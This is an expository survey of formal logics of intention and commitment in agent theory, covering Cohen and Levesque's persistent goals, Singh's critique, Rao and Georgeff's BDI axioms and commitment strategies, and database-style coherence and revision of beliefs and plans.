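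An auditor who sees the agent give up can ask what it believed at that moment. If it believed that the report hadn't arrived but still could, and that the client still wanted it, the agent did not have the relativised goal. The auditor needs to know q beforehand, because an agent that can name its q afterwards can excuse dropping any goal. Herzig and Lorini complain that q is an unspecified side condition in the definition. The auditor also has to distinguish dropping a goal from pausing work on it, since an agent that does nothing on Thursday may just be waiting for the server.

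The evidence is also incomplete until the agent drops the goal. BEFORE is a claim about the rest of the time line, so whether an agent has a persistent goal on Wednesday depends partly on what it does on Thursday. Creel points out that an agent knows its achievement goals but needn't be aware that the BEFORE clause holds, so it can be wrong about its own commitments. An agent that honestly says "yes, I'm committed to this" is therefore making a prediction that may turn out false.

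### The dentist

Persistence is also supposed to keep foreseen side effects from being intended. For the dentist's patient, realism means that the filling hurts in every world in G, so the pain is one of her goals. If she isn't in pain yet, it is also an achievement goal.

Suppose the dentist then tells her about an anaesthetic that usually works. She no longer believes that the filling must hurt, and she drops the goal of being in pain. She doesn't believe that she is in pain, and because the anaesthetic might fail, she doesn't believe that she never will be. The definition requires one of these beliefs before she drops a persistent goal, so being in pain was never one. Having the tooth filled is still a persistent goal, because nothing has happened to make her drop it.

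The definition gives the right answer here only because the dentist mentioned an anaesthetic. If nobody mentions one, the patient may go on believing that the filling will hurt until it does. In that case she keeps the goal of being in pain until she believes that she is in pain, which is all that persistence requires, so the pain is a persistent goal. Her state of mind in the waiting room could be the same in both cases.

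Creel's table of what does and doesn't follow from a persistent goal is consistent with this. Even if the patient always believes that a filling always hurts, it doesn't follow that she has a persistent goal of pain. She might already have a toothache, so pain isn't still to be achieved. Or she might learn that no dentist will ever treat her, and drop both goals while thinking she may or may not feel pain some day. These cases show that the inference isn't valid in general, but they don't apply to the ordinary patient who arrives without pain, has the filling and feels it. Creel says the definition solves the problem in many cases but not perfectly, and that Cohen and Levesque admitted this.

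The deciding factor seems to be what the patient *would* do if the pain became avoidable, but the formula depends only on what she actually does on one time line. An auditor can sometimes make the pain avoidable by offering the anaesthetic, then see whether she still looks for a way to be hurt.

### Singh's objections

In 1992 the computer scientist Munindar Singh published a critique of the theory, which Creel sets out at length. His first target is a theorem about success. Cohen and Levesque assumed that nobody pursues a goal forever, so that every goal of the form LATER p is dropped eventually. Now suppose that an agent has a persistent goal that p, that it never believes p when p is false, and that it won't come to believe p impossible before dropping the goal. The argument is short:

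1. The agent drops the goal at some point, by the assumption.
2. By then it must have believed either that p was true or that p never would be, because the goal is persistent.
3. It never believed the second, so it believed that p was true.
4. It never believes p falsely, so p was true.

Singh's example of p is that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, is on top of Mount Everest. If Singh has this as a persistent goal, never gives up hope and is never wrong about where Kohl is, then Kohl will reach the top of Everest, even if neither of them tries to make it happen.

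The first step is the problem, because a person who waits for Kohl without ever losing hope would presumably go on waiting, which the theory rules out. The assumption that agents don't pursue a goal forever was meant to be a modest claim about agents, but combined with the rule on dropping goals, it implies something about what will happen in the world. Singh adds that the theory allows an agent to put off its attempts forever and doesn't assume that an action tried often enough eventually succeeds.

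His second objection is that, on their definition, an agent can't intend to repeat an action it has just deliberately done. An achievement goal has to be something the agent believes false, and the agent believes it has just done the action. Creel gives the example of someone who jumps for the edge of a cliff, misses and lands where he started. He can still intend the whole sequence of jumping and grabbing the edge, because he hasn't completed it, but he can't intend the jump that begins it. This result also contradicts Cohen and Levesque's claim that an agent who intends to do a and then b (a; b) intends to do a.

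The third objection is about an agent with two plans that start the same way. A man who runs a cafeteria has one order for tea and one for coffee. He picks up a cup without having decided which to pour, sees that the coffee is ready, pours it and takes it to the table. Under the definition, he carried out his intention to serve coffee only if he believed, before he picked up the cup, that he was about to do the whole sequence. He didn't believe this, so the definition implies that he did not carry out his intention, even though he did every step on purpose and the customer got her coffee. Creel replies that the man can still have both intentions, since he may expect to serve some later cup in the way the definition requires. But the definition still implies that he did not carry out his intention with this cup, which is surely the more important part of the example.

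### Two ways of repairing the theory

The thesis, and a later paper by Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, also called *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2007), keep persistent goals but divide intention into a weak and a strong kind. For a state of affairs p, the definitions are

WEAK-INTEND p = P-GOAL ∃e DONE(e; p?)

STRONG-INTEND p = WEAK-INTEND p ∧ ∃e BEL HAPPENS(e; p?)

An agent weakly intends p if it is committed to doing something after which p is true, whether or not it has a plan. It strongly intends p if there is also a particular course of action that it believes it is about to take and believes will result in p. This distinction answers the third objection. The man in the cafeteria weakly intends to serve both drinks when he picks up the cup, and forms a strong intention to serve coffee when he reaches for the coffee pot.

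To deal with repetition, Creel and colleagues require that an agent intending an action also intend some outcome of it. A lumberjack can intend two identical axe swings in a row because the second should make a deeper cut. An agent still can't intend the same action with the same outcome twice in a row, but it is hard to think of a sensible plan that would need this. The man at the cliff, who didn't get the outcome he wanted from his first jump, can now intend the second.

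For the theorem about Kohl, they add a ban on endless delay. If an agent has a persistent goal and won't come to believe it impossible before dropping it, the agent must at some point form a strong intention to achieve it. Someone who wants Kohl on Everest therefore has to try eventually, and succeeds if he is right that his plan will work. This answers Singh's complaint that nobody needs to do anything, but it does so by assuming that everyone who persists in such a goal will one day believe he has a sure way of achieving it, which seems optimistic.

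A ban on endless delay also doesn't limit how long a finite delay can last. Van Zee and colleagues describe a household robot told to cook dinner for seven o'clock. The shop closes at five, so the robot puts off shopping until just before then, meets an open bridge on the way and arrives too late. They argue that Cohen and Levesque's successors treated intention as commitment to goals and neglected commitment to *when* the agent will act. Writing a deadline into p, as in "the report arrives by Friday", still permits the agent to start on Friday afternoon.

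Dividing intentions into strong and weak creates its own problems. Chisholm's driver fulfils his weak intention to kill his uncle by running him over, because the definition of weak intention no longer restricts how the killing happens, though he has no strong intention to do it that way. But a strong intention requires certainty, so a player who aims at a target he may well miss only weakly intends to hit it, even as he fires. For strong intentions, the theory in effect follows Grice rather than Bratman. Creel and colleagues also concede that their version still has the problem of logical omniscience and some of the side-effect problem.

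Other researchers simplified the logic instead. Cohen and Levesque's language includes statements about all agents and all sequences of events, and Herzig and Lorini note that some of its assumptions have no matching condition on frames. An auditor therefore has no guarantee that a list of statements has a model just because no contradiction follows from it. According to Creel and colleagues, Herzig and Longin (2004) supplied a propositional version that is sound and complete and defines intention without mentioning actions.

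Herzig and Lorini develop the theory along similar lines. They first redefine an achievement goal so that the agent doesn't yet believe p but comes to believe it in every future it has chosen. This allows an agent to have the goal of getting a report sent even if it isn't sure whether a colleague has already sent it. The original definition ruled this out because it required the agent to believe that the report hadn't gone. The change also excludes goals like "the report has gone and I don't believe that it has", which an agent could never believe it had achieved and so, they argue, would never abandon.

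They then derive persistence from a rule about how events change an agent's mind. Everyone observes each event, and the agent then keeps only the continuations of its chosen futures in which that event happened. If the agent had p as a goal, it was going to come to believe p in all of these futures, so after the event it either believes p already or still has p as a goal. The exception is an event that the agent's choices had ruled out, because then no chosen future continues and the agent has to revise its goals. With this result they no longer need the BEFORE clause, which their completeness proof doesn't cover. When an agent drops an unachieved goal, an auditor can also look for an event that the agent's choices had ruled out, which is public rather than a belief.

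In this version, an agent intends p if p is an achievement goal and it believes that others, including nature, won't bring p about without it. An agent therefore doesn't intend the sunrise if it believes the sun will rise anyway. The man in the cafeteria is no longer a problem, because the definition doesn't require him to foresee the whole sequence. The argument about Kohl also fails, because this version has no axiom that every goal is eventually dropped.

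Repeated actions are still awkward to represent. Herzig and Lorini define intending to do an action *a* as intending to be in a state where one has just done *a*, and no agent in their logic intends what it already believes to be true. An agent that has just done *a* therefore can't intend, in this sense, to do it again. It can only have what they call a present-directed intention, which is the choice that *a* happen next.

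The dentist's patient, too, can still intend the pain under this definition. Suppose she expects to go on believing that the filling will hurt. By realism, she has that belief in all the futures she has chosen. In each of them she also comes to believe that her tooth has been filled, and therefore that she is in pain, which makes the pain an achievement goal. If she also thinks that nobody will hurt her unless she turns up, she intends it. Whether she intends the pain now depends on whether she expects to change her mind, rather than on whether she would, as it did under the original definition.

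### Why most later logics start with intention

The theory considerably influenced people who build agents. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) extended it to teams by defining what it means for a group to commit jointly to a goal. Creel traces two working systems to that extension: Jennings's for industrial robotics and Tambe's STEAM, a framework for teams of software agents. He also stresses that Cohen and Levesque meant the theory as a specification for designers, not as a logic for agents to reason in, so a designer could use the idea of a persistent goal without settling every case that Singh raised.

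Logicians were less inclined to build on the definition. Herzig and Lorini call the 1990 article a mandatory reference with few direct successors, and say that most other approaches, including Rao and Georgeff's, take intention as primitive, giving it its own operator and set of worlds. This is attractive partly because Bratman had argued that intentions play a role that beliefs and desires can't, which makes it odd to define intentions in terms of other attitudes. Cohen and Levesque could answer that persistence lets a goal play that role.

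The technical reasons seem stronger. In the 1990 theory, a single formula determines what the agent is aiming at, how long it will keep trying and which side effects it intends, so fixing one part tends to disrupt another, as in the example of Chisholm's driver. When intention has its own set I, a logician can state a separate frame condition for each principle and leave the rules for giving up to separate *commitment strategies*. This requires an extra operator, and its definition doesn't explain what an intention is. But whether an agent's beliefs and intentions are consistent at a given time no longer depends on what it does later.

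## Rao and Georgeff: intention as an attitude of its own

Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic gives intention its own operator. It also models each world as a *time tree*, with a single past and a future that can branch. Cohen and Levesque's time lines represent what will happen but not what the agent could do instead.

### Worlds that branch

Each step in a tree is an event, labelled as a success or a failure. The labels distinguish failing at something from not trying it. A thief who tries to rob a bank and fails leaves the world in a different state from one who never tries.

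Two operators describe what a tree has to offer from a given moment on:

- optional(q): q is true of at least one path that starts now.
- inevitable(q): q is true of every path that starts now.

As before, ◇p means that p is true now or later, but here "later" means later on the same path. If the report agent can still get its report to the client, optional(◇ the report arrives) is true, even if the agent could also give up.

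One tree is a *sub-world* of another if it results from cutting branches off the larger one. Everything at the remaining points stays as it was, including what the agent believes and intends there. The report agent might have these three trees on Wednesday, with a working website and a courier available:

```
belief world b      draft ──┬── upload ─────── report arrives
                            ├── courier ────── report arrives
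                            └── do nothing ─── report never arrives

goal world g        draft ──┬── upload ─────── report arrives
                            └── courier ────── report arrives

intention world i   draft ───── upload ─────── report arrives
```

The agent gets from b to g by selecting the futures it wants, and from g to i by committing to one of them.

### Strong realism

*Strong realism* requires every world in B to have a sub-world in G, and a matching condition requires every world in G to have a sub-world in I. Together they guarantee that if the agent intends to have an option, it believes it has that option.

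To see why, suppose the agent intends optional(◇p), and take any world b in B. It has a sub-world g in G, which has a sub-world i in I. Since the agent intends optional(◇p), i has a path on which p comes true. That path is also in b, because i is b with some branches removed. So optional(◇p) is true at every world b in B, which means the agent believes optional(◇p).

The agent need not believe that p will happen. In the diagram, the report arrives on every path in i, so the agent intends inevitable(◇ the report arrives). But b also has a path on which the agent does nothing, so the agent believes only that the report could arrive.

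The argument works for any sentence that stays true when branches are added to a tree. Rao and Georgeff call these *O-formulas* and define them as formulas in which, outside the attitude operators, "inevitable" never occurs positively and "optional" never occurs negatively. Positive occurrences of "inevitable" are excluded because adding possible futures can make an inevitable outcome avoidable.

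The original report agent, with its broken mail server, fails this test. It intends that the report inevitably arrive by Friday, so it must believe that arrival by Friday is an option. But it also believes that no path leads to that outcome, and holding both beliefs violates axiom D.

Believing only that an outcome is possible also avoids a puzzle that Drew McDermott raised in 1982. A rescuer intends to save Little Nell, who is in mortal danger. As Meyer and colleagues tell it, he is confident that his actions will succeed, so he believes that she will be safe and drops his intention to save her. In a branching logic, he believes only that there is a way for her to be safe, so he has no reason to drop the intention.

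All this depends on the branching. If every tree had a single path, a sub-world would have the same future as the world it came from, so strong realism would put B inside G and G inside I. The agent would then believe that everything it intends will happen, as Grice held. Meyer and colleagues similarly warn against reading Cohen and Levesque's realism, BEL p → GOAL p, as simply the converse of strong realism, because in Cohen and Levesque's logic the future branches only in the agent's mind, while in Rao and Georgeff's it also branches in the world.

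Strong realism doesn't require every goal world to match a belief world, so G and I can contain trees that the agent considers impossible. Rao and Georgeff use these extra trees to show that an agent can believe something without having it as a goal, even if it will inevitably believe it forever. They use the same method to show that an agent doesn't have to adopt the expected side effects of its goals as further goals. In Cohen and Levesque's theory, the dentist's patient avoids having pain as a persistent goal only if she stops expecting it at some point, but here she can avoid this even if she expects the pain throughout.

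Strictly speaking, strong realism is a condition on models rather than frames, because whether one tree is a sub-world of another depends on which sentences are true in them. Meyer and colleagues therefore claim only that the belief–goal principle is valid on every model that meets the condition, which is weaker than correspondence.

### What the agent may be unsure of

Under strong realism, an agent can intend an outcome while doubting that it will succeed, but only if the outcome is an option in every tree in B. If the agent thinks the mail server may be up or may be down, and has no other way to send the report, then the tree with the broken server contains no path to a delivery. The agent therefore doesn't believe that delivery is an option, and can't intend it. Bratman would let the agent intend delivery, since the agent doesn't believe that it will fail.

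In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) derive the trees from a decision tree, which has decision nodes for the agent's choices and chance nodes for what the environment does. They remove each chance node and make a separate tree for each of its outcomes, so the resulting trees contain only choices. The belief relation holds the probabilities of the outcomes, and the desire relation holds the payoffs. A rule such as maximizing expected payoff then picks the paths the agent intends.

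One of Rao and Georgeff's applications was OASIS, an air-traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport. Each aircraft had its own software agent, which had a belief world for each possible wind, with branches for the speeds and heights at which the aircraft could fly. Removing the paths that missed the assigned arrival time produced the goal worlds, and keeping only the best remaining paths, such as those that used the least fuel, produced the intention worlds. Under strong realism, such an agent can have the goal of landing at 19:00 only if, in every wind it considers possible, some choice of speed and height gets the aircraft there on time. If one possible wind is too strong, every path in the belief world for that wind is removed.

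What an agent can intend therefore depends partly on how the modeller draws the trees. Suppose again that the report can go only by courier and that the agent isn't sure he will come. If the modeller treats his coming as a chance event, he comes in some trees and not in others, and the agent can't intend to send the report. If the modeller treats "call the courier" as an action that may succeed or fail, both outcomes are branches of one tree, and the agent can intend to send the report. An auditor who hears "I'm not sure the courier will come" can't tell from that statement which way of drawing the trees is right.

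By 1995 Rao and Georgeff no longer recommended strong realism for every purpose. They derive twelve BDI systems by combining the ways two sets of worlds can be related with the ways two trees can be related, and say that a designer should choose among them to suit the application. They also acknowledge that systems built on nested sub-worlds meet only some of the requirements set by the asymmetry thesis and by the need to avoid side effects. All the requirements hold if each pair of the three sets of worlds has a world in common. An auditor who wants to test only for consistency as Bratman understood it should therefore prefer this weaker condition, because under strong realism an agent that is merely unsure whether it has an option would also count as inconsistent.

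### The eight axioms

Rao and Georgeff add eight axioms to KD45 for belief and to K and D for goals and intentions. In the table, α stands for an O-formula, p for any sentence about a point in a tree, and e for a primitive action or event, which takes a single step. done(e) means that e has just occurred, and does(e) means that e comes next on every path. Both apply whether e succeeds or fails. All the conditions compare worlds at the same time. The conditions for AI4 to AI6 follow the paper's explanation, because the printed formulas differ from it.

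| Axiom | In words | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI1: GOAL α → BEL α | The agent believes it has the options that are among its goals. | Every world in B(w) has a sub-world in G(w). |
| AI2: INTEND α → GOAL α | The options it intends are among its goals. | Every world in G(w) has a sub-world in I(w). |
| AI3: INTEND does(e) → does(e) | If it intends to do e next, it does e or tries to. | None given |
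| AI4: INTEND p → BEL INTEND p | It believes it has the intentions it has. | I(w) ⊆ I(v) for every v in B(w). |
| AI5: GOAL p → BEL GOAL p | It believes it has the goals it has. | G(w) ⊆ G(v) for every v in B(w). |
| AI6: INTEND p → GOAL INTEND p | It has the goal of having its intentions. | I(w) ⊆ I(v) for every v in G(w). |
| AI7: done(e) → BEL done(e) | It notices every primitive event. | None given |
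| AI8: INTEND p → inevitable(◇¬INTEND p) | It drops every intention sooner or later. | None given |

An outside observer can use AI3 more directly than the other axioms, because it links an intention to an act. If an agent says it intends to press "send" now and then does something else, by this axiom it didn't have that intention. Since does(e) requires every path to begin with e, an agent that still has two possible next steps doesn't intend to take either. Rao and Georgeff accept that such an agent can't act intentionally until it has deliberated and chosen, and they suggest treating deliberation as an action of its own. Meyer and colleagues find the axiom rather strict, since an agent might reasonably delay an intended act.

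AI3 also limits how far the logic can follow the asymmetry thesis. The agent believes every valid sentence, so it believes that if it intends to do e next, it will. By AI4, an agent that intends to do e next believes that it intends to, so it also believes that it will do e. Intending the very next action therefore involves believing that one will attempt it, though the agent can doubt that the attempt will succeed. AI7 doesn't require it to know the outcome afterwards either, so the report agent has to notice that it sent the message but can miss that the message bounced.

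### Two errors in the axioms

We saw earlier that the paper's explanation of CI4, the condition paired with AI4, matches negative introspection of intention, although AI4 states the positive form. The formula printed for CI4 in the February 1991 technical note matches neither form. It requires that for every v in B(w), every world in I(w) is also in *B(v)*.

This must be a slip, because it would contradict much of the paper. Under KD45, B(v) is the same set as B(w), so the printed condition makes I(w) a subset of B(w). That corresponds to BEL p → INTEND p, which means that an agent that believes the sun will rise also intends it to rise. The printed condition for AI5 has the same problem and amounts to Cohen and Levesque's realism, which Rao and Georgeff set out to avoid.

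Replacing the final B in CI4 with I gives the condition in the table. That condition makes the converse of AI4 valid, but AI4 itself needs the opposite inclusion, I(v) ⊆ I(w). Imposing both inclusions would give a stronger version that Rao and Georgeff mention as an option, in which AI4 to AI6 become equivalences. No proof in the paper cites AI4, so the slip doesn't affect its theorems.

AI8 has a more serious problem, which is that no model satisfies it as stated. Under the logic's rule of *necessitation* for intentions, the agent intends every valid sentence. It therefore always intends that the report either arrive or not arrive, since this is true in every world in I, whatever I contains. AI8 requires the agent to stop intending this at some point, which it can't do. An auditor who applied the eight axioms literally would therefore find every agent incoherent.

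Rao and Georgeff mention a restriction that removes the contradiction, but for another reason. As stated, AI8 also requires agents to drop intentions to keep something going, such as keeping the client's data private. They say one could avoid this, if necessary, by applying AI8 only to formulas about actions. The contradiction makes some restriction of this kind necessary anyway. This one works because a formula such as does(e) isn't a logical truth, so an agent can eventually stop intending it without contradiction.

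One could also keep AI8 and give up necessitation for intentions, which they discuss as a partial remedy for logical omniscience. This has some appeal because an agent doesn't have to do anything to make a logical truth true. Herzig and Lorini count the intention that a logical truth hold as unwanted for this reason. But the standard definition of INTEND as truth throughout I guarantees necessitation, so the logic would need a different definition.

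### Three ways of being committed

Under AI8, every intention ends, but the axiom doesn't specify when. To specify this, Rao and Georgeff offer three *commitment strategies*, each an extra axiom that a designer can adopt. They concern intentions of the form INTEND(inevitable(◇p)), abbreviated here as J. J U q means that J stays true until q becomes true, or forever if q never does.

- *Blind*: J → inevitable(J U BEL p). The agent keeps the intention until it believes p.
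- *Single-minded*: J → inevitable(J U (BEL p ∨ ¬BEL optional(◇p))). It may also drop the intention once it no longer believes that p is an option.
- *Open-minded*: J → inevitable(J U (BEL p ∨ ¬GOAL optional(◇p))). It may also drop the intention once having p as an option is no longer among its goals.

These axioms interact with strong realism. As long as J is true, the agent also has optional(◇p) as a goal, by AI2, and believes it, by AI1. A single-minded agent that no longer believes that p is an option is therefore required, not just permitted, to drop the intention. A blind agent can't lose that belief until it believes p. Rao and Georgeff describe a blind agent as denying any change in its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments.

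Suppose the report agent plans to upload the report by Friday, then learns that the website, its only remaining route, will be down until Monday. The single-minded agent accepts the news and drops its plan for Friday. The open-minded agent does the same, because by AI1 it can't have as a goal an option it doesn't believe it has. The blind agent has to reject the news. It still intends to deliver by Friday and believes that it can, so its attitudes remain consistent and it would pass a consistency test. Its fault is ignoring evidence, which such a test doesn't measure.

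If the client cancels the order instead, only the open-minded agent is free to stop. The single-minded agent still believes that it can deliver, so it must keep both the intention and the goal. Rao and Georgeff compare a single-minded agent whose beliefs are all true to Cohen and Levesque's fanatical agent, and an open-minded agent to Cohen and Levesque's agent that can drop an intention when its reason for it has gone. The first comparison isn't exact, because the single-minded agent gives up as soon as it is unsure whether p is still an option, for instance on hearing that the website *may* be down. The fanatical agent gives up only when it believes that p will never be true.

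A designer can also mix the strategies. Rao and Georgeff find one mixture particularly interesting, an agent open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. It can change its mind about what to achieve, but it doesn't reconsider how to achieve it once it has chosen a way. In OASIS, the agent that scheduled the landings was single-minded. It kept its sequence until it believed that every aircraft had landed in that order, or no longer believed that the next aircraft could make its assigned time. A change in the wind alone didn't make it recalculate, although classical decision theory would have required it to.

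### Why a blind agent believes that it has succeeded

The paper's main theorems concern what these agents eventually come to believe. Theorem 1(a) says that if a blind agent intends that p inevitably come true, it will inevitably come to believe p:

INTEND(inevitable(◇p)) → inevitable(◇BEL p)

The proof takes four steps, again with J for the intention:

1. Suppose J is true now. By the axiom for blind commitment, J U BEL p is true on every path.
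2. By the definition of U, there are only two ways for a path to go. Either the agent believes p at some point on it, or J stays true on it forever.
3. By AI8, every path has a point at which J is false, so J doesn't stay true forever on any of them.
4. Therefore the agent believes p at some point on every path.

Step 3 applies AI8 to the intention J. If AI8 covers only actions, the proof shows at most that the agent will come to believe it has done what it intended. Rao and Georgeff state the theorem for ends as well as means, and the proof for ends requires a version of AI8 that covers ordinary states of affairs but excludes logical truths.

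The proof doesn't require the agent to do anything about p. If the report agent is blindly committed to getting its report to the client, and the server never recovers, the agent must still end up believing that the client has the report. Rao and Georgeff call an agent *competent* if whatever it believes is true. For a competent agent, Theorem 2 also implies that p comes true. This argument is very similar to Singh's about Helmut Kohl and Mount Everest, and both rest on the assumption that agents don't hold on to their intentions forever.

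The theorem needs an additional premise for the other strategies. A single-minded agent comes to believe p if it keeps believing that p is an option until then, and an open-minded agent does if it keeps that option among its goals. Rao and Georgeff concede that agents can't control whether these premises hold. They also point out that these results don't use AI3 and so hold whether or not the agent acts intentionally.

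Rao and Georgeff try to do better with Theorem 3, which concerns a single-minded agent that intends some primitive action at every moment and so, by AI3, always acts on an intention. The agent must also preserve its beliefs as it acts, so that if it believed p would still be achievable after an action, it still believes this once the action is done. Such an agent will come to believe p. They think it reasonable to expect agents to preserve beliefs in this way in a world free of surprises such as an outage. The theorem also still depends on AI8, without which the agent could spend all its time on intended actions that have nothing to do with p, while continuing to believe, correctly, that p was still an option.

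### Axioms and procedures that came later

*Decision procedures for BDI logics* (1998) supplied the complete systems and tableau tests that the 1991 paper lacked. Adding operators for belief, goals and intention doesn't put these tests in a harder complexity class than reasoning about branching time alone. No sound system of this kind can contain both unrestricted AI8 and necessitation for intentions, since no model satisfies both.

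La Torre and Parlato study a different computational problem, *model checking*, for a logic with the same semantics. Model checking tests whether a particular sentence is true in a set of worlds and relations that are given in advance as finite-state structures. An auditor who has only a list of the agent's statements lacks the description of the trees that model checking requires, but can still use a satisfiability test.

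## Whether an agent's plans can all be carried out together

Cohen and Levesque, like Rao and Georgeff, wrote mostly about what an agent will eventually achieve. A working agent's plans are more like a schedule, with an action for each date. These actions can conflict, because one may use up time or money that another needs. If an auditor asks about each action separately, the agent may honestly answer every time that it thinks it can do it, even though it can't do them all.

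### Two databases

In *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective*, Shoham (2009) suggested viewing such an agent as a planner with two databases, one for beliefs and one for intentions, where each entry has a time attached. The planner can work in any way, as long as its entries stay coherent within each database and between the two. Shoham later developed these ideas in a calendar app, Timeful.

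Van Zee, Dastani and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency Conditions for Beliefs and Intentions*, list four conditions that Shoham placed on the databases:

- The agent's beliefs are consistent.
- It intends at most one action for any given time.
- If it intends an action, it believes that the action's *postconditions*, or effects, will hold.
- If it intends an action, it doesn't believe that the action's *preconditions*, the circumstances that make it possible, fail to hold.

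The last two conditions treat effects and preconditions differently. An agent that intends to take the train to Paris tomorrow has to believe that it will be in Paris. It doesn't have to believe that there are tickets left, but it mustn't believe that they have sold out. Shoham thought this matched how planners work. They add any action that their beliefs don't rule out, then build further plans assuming they will perform it, and often establish the preconditions only at the end.

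### A workshop and a conference

Icard, Pacuit and Shoham turned the proposal into a logic in 2010. They describe the future as a set of paths, each with one action at every time step. They call an agent coherent if, on some possible path, the precondition of every intended action holds when the agent means to perform it.

An agent can meet this condition even if it can't carry out its plans, as van Zee and Doder (2016), in *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective (Preliminary Version)*, show with an example. The agent intends to go to a workshop at time 0 and a conference at time 1, but it believes that its budget covers only one of them. Two of the paths it considers possible are these:

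```
         time 0             time 1
now ──┬── workshop ───────── nothing
      └── nothing ────────── conference
```

On the lower path, the agent has its whole budget at time 0, so the precondition for going to the workshop holds. It does nothing, so it still has the money at time 1, and the precondition for going to the conference also holds. Both preconditions hold on the same path, so the agent counts as coherent, even though it can afford the conference only because it skipped the workshop.

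Van Zee and colleagues had already given a more extreme example in 2015. A household robot intends to fetch the newspaper, bring it to its owner and then make breakfast. In their model, the preconditions of all three actions hold on a path where the robot does none of them.

To repair the condition, van Zee and Doder give preconditions to sequences of actions as well as to single ones. If pre(workshop, conference)₀ is true, the agent can go to the workshop at time 0, and once it has gone, the precondition for the conference holds at time 1. Coherence now requires

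◇₀ pre(workshop, conference)₀

where ◇₀ means "on some path that is possible at time 0". This is false at every model of the agent's beliefs, so the agent is incoherent. The two separate claims, ◇₀ pre(workshop)₀ and ◇₀ pre(conference)₁, are both still true.

An auditor can ask whether the agent could still go to the conference after paying for the workshop, rather than asking about each event separately. With more than two plans, the question has to cover all of them together. If the budget covers any two of three events but not all three, an agent that intends to go to all three will still pass every test that covers only two.

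An agent that doesn't know its budget is coherent, because its beliefs only have to allow that it can do everything it intends. This requirement is close to Bratman's strong consistency and weaker than Rao and Georgeff's strong realism, which would require the agent to believe that it has the option of doing everything it intends.

The definition allows any way of filling free time steps between the intended actions, so checking the condition can take a lot of computation. With ten available actions and six free steps, there are a million sequences to consider. The definition also counts some unwelcome plans as coherent. Van Zee and colleagues describe a robot that can afford food or cleaning equipment, but not both, and intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 2. Its plans are coherent if it could rob a bank at time 1. If robbing the bank is the only way to make both purchases,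 the robot's beliefs and intentions together imply that it will do so, though it never intended to.

They suggest giving the robot the belief that it will never rob a bank, or removing robbery from its available actions. The first remedy is awkward because a well-behaved robot might be able to rob a bank but be resolved not to. The intention database can't record that resolve, since it contains only actions to perform at particular times. An auditor would do well to ask how the agent expects to carry out its plans, as well as whether it can.

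### Beliefs that rest on plans

Shoham's third condition would revive the problem of Little Nell, whose rescuer drops his plan because he expects it to work, if agents had only one kind of belief. Van Zee and Doder therefore distinguish two kinds. *Strong beliefs* are about what is possible or inevitable however the agent chooses to act. *Weak beliefs* are what the agent gets by adding to these the assumption that it will do everything it intends, along with whatever follows. In symbols, with SB for the strong beliefs, I now for the intention database and Cn for "all the consequences of",

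WB = Cn(SB ∪ {do(a)ₜ : (a, t) is in I})

The belief database contains only strong beliefs, so the rescuer's planner can take into account that Nell isn't safe unless he acts. If the agent with the limited budget decides to attend only the conference, it weakly believes that it will attend but strongly believes only that it can.

This distinction partly supports both sides of the dispute over whether intending involves believing. An agent that intends an action always weakly believes that it will perform it, as Grice held. It need not strongly believe this, and strong beliefs need only meet the kind of consistency requirement that Bratman defended.

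The weak beliefs are still rather odd. The traveller weakly believes that it will be in Paris tomorrow but may not even weakly believe that it can get a ticket. Van Zee and colleagues ask whether the second belief should follow from the first. In their logic it doesn't, because a precondition is sufficient but not necessary for an action to be possible. They defend this by arguing that people often commit to an action before working out how to do it.

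An agent's weak beliefs can be consistent even when its plans are incoherent. Suppose the agent believes that the precondition for attending both events fails, but has no belief that rules out its attending both anyway. Adding the assumption that it will attend both produces no contradiction. The example that van Zee and colleagues give of this doesn't work, because their robot also believes that it can't make both purchases. They do prove that an agent with coherent plans always has consistent weak beliefs.

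Asking an agent what it expects to happen is a lenient test of whether its plans can be carried out. If it answers that the client will have the report on Friday, the auditor can ask whether this would still be true if the agent gave up its plan to send the report. If not, the expectation depends on the plan and is not evidence that the plan can be carried out.

When an agent drops an intention, it also loses the weak beliefs that depended on that intention. Suppose a robot intends to buy food at time 0 and cook it at time 1, then decides to buy cleaning equipment at time 1 instead. The new plan uses the time set aside for cooking and the money needed for food, so the robot drops both earlier plans. Its strong beliefs stay the same, but it stops expecting to have food and starts expecting to have cleaning equipment.

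Under Van Zee and colleagues' formal definition, dropping one intention never makes the rest incoherent, because an agent that can carry out a whole set of plans can carry out any part of it. This doesn't quite match the chain reaction they also describe, in which dropping one intention removes beliefs and so forces out further intentions. A robot that deletes only its plan to buy food can keep its plan to cook, because it could still buy food. If there is no other way to get food, its weak beliefs still include that it will buy some. It has to drop the plan to cook only when its strong beliefs change, for instance when it learns that it has no money. So if an agent cancels its shopping but leaves dinner in its diary, the auditor should ask where it thinks the food will come from before finding fault.

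### Revising beliefs and plans

An agent often has to take in news and new plans together, and van Zee and colleagues give rules for doing so. The agent first revises its strong beliefs, ignoring its intentions, so that wanting to do something can't lead it to believe the action is possible. This step follows the *AGM postulates*, a standard set of rules for belief change named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Among other things, the postulates require the agent to accept the news and to keep all its old beliefs if they are compatible with it.

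The agent then revises its intentions so that they are coherent with its new beliefs. It adopts the new intention if that intention is coherent on its own, even if this means dropping every old one. (The rules assume that the planner has already decided the new intention is worth having.) It adds no other intentions, and it drops an old one only if it can't keep it along with the others it keeps. An agent that learns that its budget covers only one event may therefore give up either the workshop or the conference, but not both.

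An agent that takes in a new belief and a new intention one after the other can end up with different plans than if it considers both at once. In one example, an agent plans to go to the dentist and then out to eat. It learns that it can't eat after the dentist, and it also decides to go to the cinema at the time it had planned to eat. If it considers both at once, it keeps the dentist appointment and replaces the meal with the film. If it first learns that it can't eat after the dentist, it may cancel the appointment to keep the meal, then cancel the meal to see the film, and end up with only the film. Two copies of an agent can therefore report different plans because they received the same information in a different order, even though both are still coherent.

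By the main theorem, a procedure obeys these rules exactly when a ranking and a selection function can describe it. The ranking orders possible models by how plausible the agent finds them. After hearing news, the agent believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible models in which the news is true. The selection function then picks which intentions to keep, given the revised beliefs and the new intention. The theorem covers beliefs and plans up to a fixed date, because without a limit, stating everything the agent believes might take an infinitely long sentence. Icard and colleagues had claimed a similar theorem, but van Zee and Doder argue that its proof relies on a circular definition and fails for some beliefs about what is possible.

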